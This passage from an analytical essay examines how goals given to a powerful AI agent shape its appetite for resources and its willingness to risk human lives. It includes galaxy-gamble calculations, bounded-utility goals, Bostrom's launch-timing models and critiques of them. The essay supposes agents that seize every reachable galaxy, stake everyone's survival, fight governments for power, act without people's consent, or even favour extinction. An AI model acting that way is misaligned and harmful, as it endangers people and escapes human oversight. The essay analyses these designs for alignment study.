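| Rolling list after 1,000 years | 170 trillion | 15.6 | 39.3 | 60% |
| Rolling list after 2,000 years | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 | 29.3 | 81% |

Moving from one galaxy to all of them adds 23.7 to each person's welfare in every row. People on a longer list have less to begin with, so the same gain is worth a bigger risk.

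An agent that counts only the fixed list of 8.2 billion people still has some reason to acquire every accessible galaxy, because logarithmic welfare keeps rising with resources, but that reason becomes very weak. The last galaxy would add about 0.4 points of welfare in total, shared among 8.2 billion people, whereas an agent with a total welfare goal could use it to support 3.7 × 10²⁰ new lives at welfare 1. Even the 0.4 figure assumes that someone who already has two galaxies would be better off with a third.

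## Does a welfare goal ever have enough?

The shape of the welfare curve determines whether a third galaxy would benefit someone who already has two. Under diminishing returns, each extra unit of resource adds less welfare than the last, but welfare may still keep rising forever. A goal is resource-satiable only if an agent can achieve almost all of its possible value with a small share of the available resources. A logarithmic curve has diminishing returns everywhere but no upper limit. The curve 1 − 1/r, where r is a person's resources, also has diminishing returns, but it is capped, and a person with 100 units already has 99% of the maximum possible welfare.

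### Gambling the Milky Way

Suppose the 8.2 billion people now alive own the Milky Way in equal shares. If it has 100 billion stars, each person owns about 12. An agent acting for them can keep those shares or gamble them for equal shares of all 20 billion accessible galaxies. If the gamble fails, everyone dies, and the outcome has a value of zero.

If one unit of resource is a power supply of 1 kilowatt, about ten times what a human body runs on, then a life on 1 kilowatt has zero welfare. A star like the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²³ kilowatts. Twelve of them supply about 4.6 × 10²⁴ kilowatts, which has a natural logarithm of 56.8. Multiplying that supply by 20 billion adds ln(20 billion), or 23.7, for a welfare of 80.5. The highest acceptable chance of losing is therefore 1 − 56.8/80.5, or 29%.

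| Goal | Value with the Milky Way | Value with all galaxies | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, free to create people | 1 | 20 billion | 99.999999995% |
| Fixed population, welfare ln r | 56.8 | 80.5 | 29% |
| Fixed population, prioritarian (square root of ln r) | 7.5 | 9.0 | 16% |
| Fixed population, welfare 1 − 1/r | just under 1 | just under 1 | 2 in 10²⁵ |

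In the total row, the Milky Way counts as 1, and the other rows give the value per person. An agent with a total goal accepts almost any risk because it can fill each new galaxy with new people. The other agents can only make the same 8.2 billion people richer.

The 29% figure hardly depends on the brightness of the stars. It would be 30% if the average star gave off a tenth as much power as the Sun. The amount of resource at which welfare is zero matters more. When a galaxy supplied only 10²¹ units, an agent with the same 8.2 billion beneficiaries accepted a risk of up to 48%. Each unit was worth 38 trillion kilowatts, so people started with much less welfare to lose.

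The most important assumption is that people lose everything if the gamble fails. If they lost only half their stars, then with logarithmic welfare each person would stand to lose 0.7 points and gain 23.7, so the agent would accept up to a 97% chance of losing. If they lost 99% of their stars, it would still accept up to 84%. Even on the capped curve, the agent would accept a 50% chance of losing half the stars, because the possible gain and loss are equally tiny. An agent with a satiable goal still prefers more to less, but it won't risk anything important to get more.

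### How sharply the curve bends

Economists measure how sharply a curve like this bends by its curvature, γ. One more unit benefits someone who has r units by 1/r^γ, so doubling a person's resources divides the benefit of the next unit by 2^γ. If welfare is set to zero at r = 1, welfare at r is (r^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), which is 1 − 1/r when γ = 2 and approaches ln r as γ approaches 1. Welfare grows without limit as a power of r when γ is below 1, but it can never exceed 1/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1.

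The next table repeats the Milky Way gamble for a fixed population with different curvatures.

| Curvature | Limit on a person's welfare | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 99.9993% |
| 0.9 | none | 91% |
| 1 (logarithm) | none | 29% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 in 10²⁵ |

The agent's answer falls from 91% to 0.3% as the curvature rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Nobody can measure the curvature of welfare to within 0.1 at 10²⁴ kilowatts per person. So a designer who gave an agent a fixed list of beneficiaries would know that it had no reason to create people, but not whether it would gamble with the lives of the people on the list.

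Whether a logarithmic welfare curve is satiable depends on what share of the possible welfare counts as almost all of it. About 6,500 stars, shared among everyone, would give people half the welfare they could get from all the accessible galaxies. Reaching 90% would take about 6 million galaxies, or 0.03% of the total, but reaching 99% would take 9 billion. On the capped curve, reaching 99% takes 100 kilowatts per person, which the whole population could get from about half a percent of the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

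Everyday experience suggests that the welfare gained from extra resources falls sharply as people get richer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that a vastly richer economy could use a small fraction of its output to nearly satisfy many values that have diminishing returns. They calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. They also think most people would rather be sure of having power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. But they limit their claim about diminishing returns to "reasonable expenditure brackets", and twelve stars per person is far outside any bracket anyone has observed.

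There is also some psychological evidence for a logarithm. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, reports that our sensations of light, sound and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and suggests that pleasant feelings may do the same. However, this might hold only within one kind of experience. In the paper's example, holding twins would not give you double the joy of holding one new baby, but ice cream may give only a minute fraction of that joy. An agent that controlled galaxies could look for better kinds of experience instead of intensifying familiar ones.

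### Buying time

The gamble so far assumes that resources make lives richer but not longer. Bostrom concluded that if people could also use resources to live longer and increase their mental powers, without sharply falling returns, settling the local supercluster would have astronomical expected value for people alive today, even if they were unlikely to live to see it.

Suppose welfare adds up over time, and each year lived on r units is worth ln r. Someone with R units can live for R/r years, with a lifetime welfare of (R/r) ln r. The same formula applies to dividing R units among many people, with years in place of lives. The best plan again uses e units (about 2.7) a year and yields R/e in welfare. With 100 units, one person living for 37 years has as much total welfare as 37 people living for one year each. Doubling the resources doubles this welfare, so an agent serving a fixed population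 would accept the same 99.999999995% risk as an agent with a total goal, even though it creates no new people.

The capped curve limits how good a year can be, but a person who can always add another year of life has no limit on lifetime welfare. The best plan is then to spend 2 units a year, which gives total welfare of R/4.

However, people need enough time to use the resources. Twelve stars supply a person with 4.6 × 10²⁴ kilowatts, and someone living at the ordinary pace would want only 2.7 kilowatts. They could save the rest of the energy for use long after the stars had burned out, if the storage lasted that long. Otherwise the surplus could only make each year richer, and the answer to the gamble test would return to 29%.

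Running minds faster only modestly increases the risk the agent would accept. If everyone lived a million subjective years per calendar year, each subjective year would have a millionth of the energy, and the agent would accept a 36% risk instead of 29%. To use twelve stars at the best rate, a person would have to live about 10²⁴ times faster than we do, or live in very many places at once. The second option raises the question of whether copies count as new people.

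A person with greater mental capacity could use more resources without needing more time. If a mind that used twice as much power could have twice as much welfare, one person could use all the energy from a galaxy's stars as fast as they produced it. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind of that size would either think very slowly or work more like a large group of separate minds.

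People may also value each extra year less the more years they have. A typical estimate from health economics puts the curvature for length of life at 0.26, which makes a life of x years worth x^0.74. Doubling the length of a life then multiplies its value by 1.67 instead of 2, but value still has no upper limit. If lifespan grows in proportion to resources, a life 20 billion times as long is worth about 42 million times as much, and the agent would accept up to a 99.999998% chance of losing everything to get it.

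An estimate based on ordinary human lifespans probably does not apply to billions of years. Someone with 40 years left and a curvature of 0.26 should accept a coin toss between immediate death and living more than 102 further years, however many more. Yet *Beyond Existential Risk* reports straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to take a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If we take these refusals at face value, people think their present lives have more than half the value that any life could have, which is impossible if that value has no upper limit. The paper warns that a desire not to die may have influenced the answers.

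Some people would presumably accept. The same paper lists living as long as possible, and collecting cosmic resources as others collect stamps, as self-interested desires that might be roughly linear in resources. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a single person with such a desire among 8.2 billion could make the whole goal insatiable. Once everyone else had almost all the welfare they could have, the agent would give that person all the remaining galaxies.

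### Limits on the value of a whole world

A limit on each person's welfare does not curb an agent's appetite for resources if the agent can create more people. A designer could instead limit the value of everyone's combined welfare. One version, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls bounded total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare to get a total, S, and then applies a function f(S) that always rises with S but never exceeds some limit.

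Common sense seems to favour a low limit. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any time. Everyone is wonderfully happy and free, wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same example and suggests that no future could be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. An agent with a total welfare goal would take the gamble, because the accessible universe has about 10²² stars and the utopia needs only one.

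Refusing the gamble shows only that the best possible future is less than 1,000 times as good as the utopia. To show that the utopia has at least half of all possible value, one would also have to refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction. But even a limit of 1,000 times the utopia's value is low on a cosmic scale. If value is S/(S + K), where K is a constant, and the utopia reaches a thousandth of the limit, a civilisation that filled the Milky Way with such utopias would be within one part in 100 million of the limit.

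A limit also stops an agent from making large sacrifices for tiny chances of enormous rewards. If no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount, for any sacrifice there is a probability so small that no reward offered at that probability could justify the sacrifice.

The agent's behaviour depends on whether the limit applies to the whole universe or only to the difference its civilisation makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a limit on the whole universe the most natural version, but they argue that it barely reduces the agent's appetite for resources. The universe very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations, so anything ours could add would be a small change to a huge total. A curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so in practice the agent would treat value as proportional to resources.

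The curve determines how small the stretch must be. In this example, S is the number of galaxies put to good use, and K is one galaxy. An agent that has one galaxy can gamble it for all 20 billion. The table compares an otherwise empty universe with one that already contains about 3 trillion equally well-used galaxies, roughly the number there would be if the universe were 154 times the size of the accessible part.

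| Value of the universe | Highest acceptable risk, nobody else | Highest acceptable risk, 3 trillion other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| S/(S + K) | 50% | 99.999999995% |
| 1 − e^(−S/K) | 37% | 37% |

The argument works for S/(S + K), which gets closer to a straight line as the total grows. It fails for the exponential curve because the other galaxies reduce the value of every option by the same factor, which doesn't affect the choice. The hyperbolic tangent, which *Beyond Existential Risk* gives as an example of a bounded function, behaves like the exponential curve once the total is large.

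Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that it makes no sense to set K at one galaxy for a universe that already contains trillions of good ones. If K is 3 trillion galaxies, both curves give 99.999999995%, with or without the other civilisations. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the goal is insatiable because of the high limit rather than the presence of aliens.

As with average goals, the agent must also be certain that the aliens exist. If there is even a 1% chance that the rest of the universe is empty, an agent that uses S/(S + K), with K at one galaxy, goes back to accepting only about 50%, because its choices matter much more in an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill's "very likely" is therefore not enough when the limit is low.

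*Beyond Existential Risk* also objects that a limit on the value of the universe, like the average view, violates separability, because the welfare of ancient societies and distant aliens would affect what is best today.

### Limiting only the difference one makes

Suppose the limit applies instead to how much better the agent's civilisation makes the universe. Other civilisations then have no effect on the agent's appetite, and if the limit is low, a few stars may be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

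For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10. Plan A adds 10 either way, so the universe ends up worth 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and adds 1 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 21 or 11. Plan B is clearly better for the universe, because an even chance of 11 or 21 is better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But if the agent values making a difference of d at d/(d + 10), plan A scores 0.50 and plan B averages 0.38, so the agent chooses plan A.

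An agent could apply the limit to good and bad things separately and then add the results. It would soon have enough resources for happiness, but it might want many more to prevent misery. Suppose the limits are 1 and −1, and one star's worth of happiness scores 0.5 while one star's worth of misery scores −0.5. If a civilisation fills 10²² stars with happy people but devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to misery, the happiness scores almost 1 and the misery about −0.5. The civilisation is then worth about as much as a single utopia around one star.

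The agent could instead subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this odd too. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out the happiness elsewhere, so that the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding one utopia around one star would then raise the future's value to at least half of the best possible.

A lower limit on value is hard to defend under either method. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system full of beings living long lives of excruciating suffering. Making that system ten times as large seems to make it about ten times as bad, however bad it already was. But if the value of happiness is capped at a low level and the badness of misery has no limit, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a chance of about one in 10²² of that future would make humanity's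 survival bad in expectation, so the agent might try to bring about extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a goal with a low limit on the difference one makes, applied to the balance of good and bad, is probably the only kind that is easy to satisfy. They consider it implausible as an account of what is good. A designer might still want it, because a goal that is wrong about ethics can still keep an agent from risking everyone's life to gain another galaxy. But a tendency to favour extinction is as serious a flaw in a design as in a moral theory.

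### Gathering resources to make sure

An agent may keep acquiring resources even after it has achieved its goal. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if it gives up nothing to get the resources and no other action has a higher expected value. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, makes the same point about an agent that wants ten paperclips, for which becoming more certain is always worth more than stopping.

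Bostrom extends this to an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant resources to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. Getting those resources might take very little initial investment, because one successful self-reproducing probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. A welfare goal gives an agent at least as much reason to gather distant resources, because people remain vulnerable however well off they are.

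Suppose 8.2 billion people already have nearly all the welfare the capped curve allows. With one galaxy, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually losing them all to some disaster, and this risk falls in proportion to the number of galaxies it can use for defence. A second galaxy then adds 0.05% to expected value, and the 20-billionth adds about 2.5 parts in 10²⁴. If taking more galaxies has no downside, the agent will take them all, but it would accept no more than a 0.1% chance of disaster to get them. A goal can therefore lead an agent to take every available galaxy while giving it almost no reason to gamble for them.

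People stop counting their paperclips because they have other things to do, but an agent with a single goal has nothing else to do. To stop it, a designer has to make taking the next galaxy lower its score by more than the galaxy adds. One remedy is a fixed penalty, c, for each galaxy it takes, measured as a fraction of the value of everyone's welfare. If the penalty is small, the agent would stop at about √(0.001/c) galaxies, which is about 32,000 for a penalty of one trillionth. To keep it to one galaxy, the penalty would have to be at least 0.0005, because a second galaxy would add that much by halving the remaining risk.

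A penalty for using resources goes beyond a pure welfare goal, because leaving an empty galaxy alone makes nobody's life better. A welfare goal could justify similar restraint only if someone else would benefit from the galaxy.

A designer could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 99.9% sure that everyone is safe. The agent would then no longer be maximising expected value, and it would have no reason either to take a second galaxy or to leave it alone. The designer would therefore still need to add a penalty for taking more resources. This time even the smallest penalty would be enough, because the agent would gain nothing from greater certainty.

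## How much haste comes from caring about people alive today?

An agent that needs very few resources can still be in a great hurry to get them. Suppose it serves only the 8.2 billion people now alive, and their welfare follows the capped curve, so a small part of the sunlight reaching Earth would be enough for them. About 170,000 people die every day, and nothing the agent achieves later can help them. It also can't make up for their deaths by helping people born later, because its goal doesn't count those people.

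### Speed against safety

Bostrom argued in 2003 that the urgency of preventing human extinction, for a person-affecting utilitarian, depends on whether anyone now alive will live long enough to use much of the accessible universe. If nobody will, extinction is bad for existing people mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of their lives. That makes it a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, which is very important but need not outrank everything else. If some people might live that long, extinction would also deprive them of an immense future. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of anyone alive today living that long below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong.

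Safety matters more in the second case than in the first, but so does speed, because the technology that keeps today's people alive has to arrive before they die.

Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, success would give them 1,400, and waiting would raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%. If one in 40 of them dies each year, waiting is worthwhile for their sake for only about six months. On the total view, Bostrom estimated that a gain of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

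### The go/no-go model

The figures of 40 and 1,400 years come from a later working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Bostrom asks when humans should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if they care only about those who already exist. Some critics compare developing AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

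The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

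If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. This applies the gamble test to years of life instead of galaxies. If life after the launch were twice as good as life today, the limit would be 98.6%. If instead medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Most of these lessons carry over to an AI that already has a person-affecting goal. The main risk Bostrom considers is that people will launch a machine with the wrong goal. An agent with the right goal would face other gambles, such as releasing a treatment before testing it fully or fighting a government for control of its power stations. It would still have to weigh the deaths during a delay against the risk the delay removes, and the same arithmetic applies to any gamble that could kill everyone. But Bostrom's rates of safety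 progress need not apply, and neither do his warnings that a political moratorium on AI could backfire, for example by driving the work underground.

The prize is also different from the one in the galaxy gamble. It is medicine, which an agent could probably develop without leaving the Earth.

### How long to wait

In the next version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety saves more expected years of life than are lost to deaths in the meantime. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

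If risk falls by 10% a year, that threshold is 19%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in about eight months. The table gives the best wait for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
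| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the top row corrects a misprint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whose published table gives 14.3 years. A reader who recomputed the results noticed that 14.3 does not fit the formula.

Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls slowly, because a short wait is enough when it falls quickly. But if the risk falls very slowly, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. When it falls by 1% a year, the optimal choice in the model is to launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

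The best wait hardly changes if people could live far longer than 1,400 years, a figure some readers called arbitrary. Even if success made people immortal, the threshold at 10% a year would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once the benefit of success is large, increasing it raises the value of launching now and of launching later by almost the same proportion. A person-affecting agent that expects to give each person a galaxy therefore has little more reason to hurry than one that expects to give them a long and comfortable life on Earth.

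The assumption about deaths matters much more. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1 in 40, which gives people 40 more years on average. With 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply in old age, so a constant rate puts far too many deaths in the first few years. If his formula uses the actual rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about a decade instead of eight months. In the delay test, the acceptable wait for one percentage point less risk rises from six months to just under two years.

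A total goal would justify waiting much longer than a decade. Suppose the only loss from waiting is that one part in 5 billion of the accessible galaxies becomes unreachable each year. An agent with a total goal would then wait about 175 years for the same 20% risk to fall to around 2 in a billion. If civilisation also faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, the agent would wait only about 29 years.

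Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk for humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, since they fear their own deaths as well as humanity's.

### Better lives and discounted years

Bostrom also considers pure time preference, which gives later years of life less weight merely because they are later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 of today's years, while the 40 years without a launch are worth 18. People then have much less to gain from launching, so the best wait is longer. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it rises from 9.4 years without discounting to 11.3 years.

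The effect reverses if life after the launch is much better than life now. Bostrom's formula gives these waits for the same starting risk and rate of progress:

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries, which account for all of the gain if success only makes life longer. But it also makes an agent dislike postponing a better life. Without discounting, improving the quality of life afterwards hardly shortens the wait, because people who survive will enjoy the improvement for centuries either way.

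Diminishing returns from extra years of life favour waiting. With the health economists' curvature of 0.26, the highest acceptable risk in the undiscounted go/no-go model falls from 97% to 93%. In the timing model, with 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch, the wait for a 50% risk rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. A curvature of 0.35, near the top of the range in the literature, raises it to 9.0 years.

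These changes are modest. The people in Forethought's straw polls who refused to gamble their lives would presumably want to wait until the risk was far below the model's recommended level.

### Slowing down at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to advance in a burst once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the system exists today and its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. With discounting, better lives and diminishing returns included, the best pause ends at one of these slowdowns, after about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

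If the system is still five years away and researchers would reduce the risk by only 5% a year until then, it is better to build it sooner and pause afterwards, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% starting risk and complete freedom to speed up, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

Safety tests can delay a launch or bring it forward. In one scenario they delay it by just over a year on average and reduce the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they bring it forward by two years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because once a system has passed enough tests, waiting longer no longer justifies the deaths that occur in the meantime. Likewise, an agent in a hurry to save lives has reason to quickly reach the point where it can learn most about a dangerous plan, then stop and test it.

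### The old, the young and the badly off

The best date overall will be too early for some people and too late for others, depending on how long they expect to live. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait nearly 13 years.

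Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick are less able to wait, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The strength of this effect depends on what makes someone badly off. The old, who want to hurry, get extra weight if the measure is years left to live, while the young get it if the measure is years lived so far. Bostrom rejects counting only the years lived so far. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. Counting the total length of each life treats them equally,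 and Bostrom thinks it would still favour speed in rich countries, where today's young people can expect to live longer in total than most of today's old people.

The exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer, even for centuries, adds little. The young then become the worse off, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70. People over 70 would lose little if a launch failed, but they also have less to gain from a successful one, so the best wait becomes considerably longer.

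Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against the idea that extra years stop adding value at 70. It is much weaker evidence that the 900th year of a life would be worth as much as the 30th, and the 97% figure depends on the value of such late years.

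### Consent, fairness and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström strongly criticizes the paper for not addressing consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people's preferences match those assumed in the model. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this.

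In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and may want their children to flourish or the world to continue. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours speed. On consent, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still use an analysis of the risks. This answers the charge that he wants to overrule the patient, but not Häggström's claim that nobody may operate without permission. An agent with a pure welfare goal would need permission only where asking for it made people's lives go better.

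Bostrom's go/no-go model also raises a problem of distribution. He notes that the risk in it can stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die, so a 90% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 90% of people. The model therefore implies that killing 90% of people would be justified if it let the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom has replied that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected results are the same, and that egalitarians may object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies rely on something other than the sum of existing people's welfare, so an agent that cared only about that sum would have no reason to accept either.

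Unequal benefits would also lower the acceptable risk. If success gave only a tenth of people 1,400 years of life and left the others with 40, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model doesn't include these, since its worst outcome is that everyone dies.

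The most common complaint was that the paper leaves out future people. One reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. This is slightly overstated, because risking 40 years of life to gain 1,400 is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 1 in 35, and no medieval elixir offered that. But under the go/no-go model, a generation that did have such a chance should have taken it, and none of us would have been born.

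Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The charge is partly fair, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only on one moral view. But the paper does say that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

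The extreme haste depends on giving future people no weight at all, and even a small concern for them would make the wait much longer. The reader who found the misprint asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the chance that the launch kills everyone falls from 19% to about 6%.

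### Slowing ageing or preserving people first

If deaths cause the haste, an agent could try to prevent them before taking any larger risk. In the formula for the best time to launch, m₀ equals m₁ when people die as rarely before the launch as they would afterwards, and the threshold is then zero. If success would bring only longer life, the agent then has no reason to take any risk.

Waiting can become more acceptable before a cure is available. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, and fewer people would die than in 10 years of waiting today.

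Some haste would remain if success also made life better and the agent discounted the future. In the scenario with a burst of early progress, a 50% starting risk and 3% discounting, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate immediately fell to 1 in 1,400. With 1.5% discounting, the pause would be 14.9 years.

Several readers thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely such a cure is without superintelligence. He models the cure's effect but doesn't give its probability, and his main results assume that death rates stay as they are. The missing estimate matters less for an agent that is already highly capable, because it could work on the cure itself.

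Cryonics would have a similar effect. It involves storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said there was a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough for revival, and agreed that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would lengthen the best wait. But he thought the social obstacles to cryonics were formidable, and almost nobody signs up.

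Suppose everyone who died during the wait were preserved, and a successful launch would let the agent revive half of them. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to about seven years. If the agent could revive 90% of them, the best wait would be about 30 years. Even a doubtful method is useful, because people who are not preserved are certain to be lost. Freezers and laboratories also need no resources from beyond the Earth, so an agent could remove most of its reason to hurry without any expansion.

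Mortality also limits how far the agent has reason to expand. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the chance that even one of today's 8.2 billion people would still be alive at home after 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, is less than 1 in 10²¹. Distant galaxies can benefit existing people only if those people live far longer than Bostrom assumes, or if the agent can preserve them until then. In either case a delay of a few centuries would be nearly harmless, so an agent able to give today's people other galaxies would have little reason to hurry.

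## What discounting the future does to reach and to speed

An agent with a total goal can wait for centuries, but it loses most of that patience if it discounts, giving benefits less weight the later they come. Under exponential discounting at a rate of d a year, welfare t years from now is weighted by e^(−dt). At 1% a year, welfare in 100 years counts for 37% as much as welfare today, and welfare in 1,000 years counts for less than one part in 20,000.

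### Impatience and the risk of extinction

An agent with no pure time preference, which values a benefit equally whenever it occurs, might still give less weight to plans for the distant future, because there may be nobody left to benefit. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, a plan to help people in 1,000 years has only a 37% chance of helping anyone.

The economist Nicholas Stern used this 0.1% figure in his review of climate policy. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* explains that he added it to an allowance for future people being richer. William Nordhaus complained that Stern's low rate "magnifies impacts in the distant future" and preferred 4.3%, only part of which was pure time preference. At 4.3%, a $100 benefit a century from now is worth $1.48 today.

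A welfare goal needs no separate discount for extinction risk or rising wealth. An agent that maximises expected value already multiplies each benefit by its probability, and the welfare curve already makes an extra unit of resources worth less to someone rich. No fact about the world implies pure time preference, so the designer has to add it deliberately.

The two kinds of discounting also lead to different behaviour. An agent that discounts only for the risk of extinction has a reason to reduce that risk, because its discount rate falls if it succeeds. Even a small chance of success greatly increases the weight it gives to the far future. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a 0.1% annual risk will last forever, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk will end after 1,000 years. It then gives welfare in a million years about 0.4% of the weight it gives welfare today. With a pure time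 preference of 0.1% a year, that figure would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

### Should a goal include pure time preference?

Parfit (1981) attacked discounting people's welfare in public policy. He pointed out that at 5% a year, effects next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years. The actual ratio is about 16,000. Nobody thinks an injury matters 1% less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and it is hard to see why years should be different. For an agent that settles space, a discount of 1% a year is also a discount of at least 1% per light year, because nothing travels faster than light.

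Some economists reply that governments should use market interest rates, which reflect how people actually trade the present against the future. But those rates mostly show how much people value their own later consumption, and they are weak evidence of how much the welfare of someone born in 2300 matters.

A better argument is that an agent without time preference might keep investing and never spend anything on welfare. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. If welfare rises with the logarithm of spending and invested resources keep growing, the best plan is to spend a fraction of them each year equal to the discount rate, such as 1% a year at a 1% rate. An agent with a zero discount rate would therefore spend nothing, because it could always do more good by waiting. This is a problem for a goal with an endless future,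 but the accessible universe is finite, so growth must eventually stop, and the agent can then start spending.

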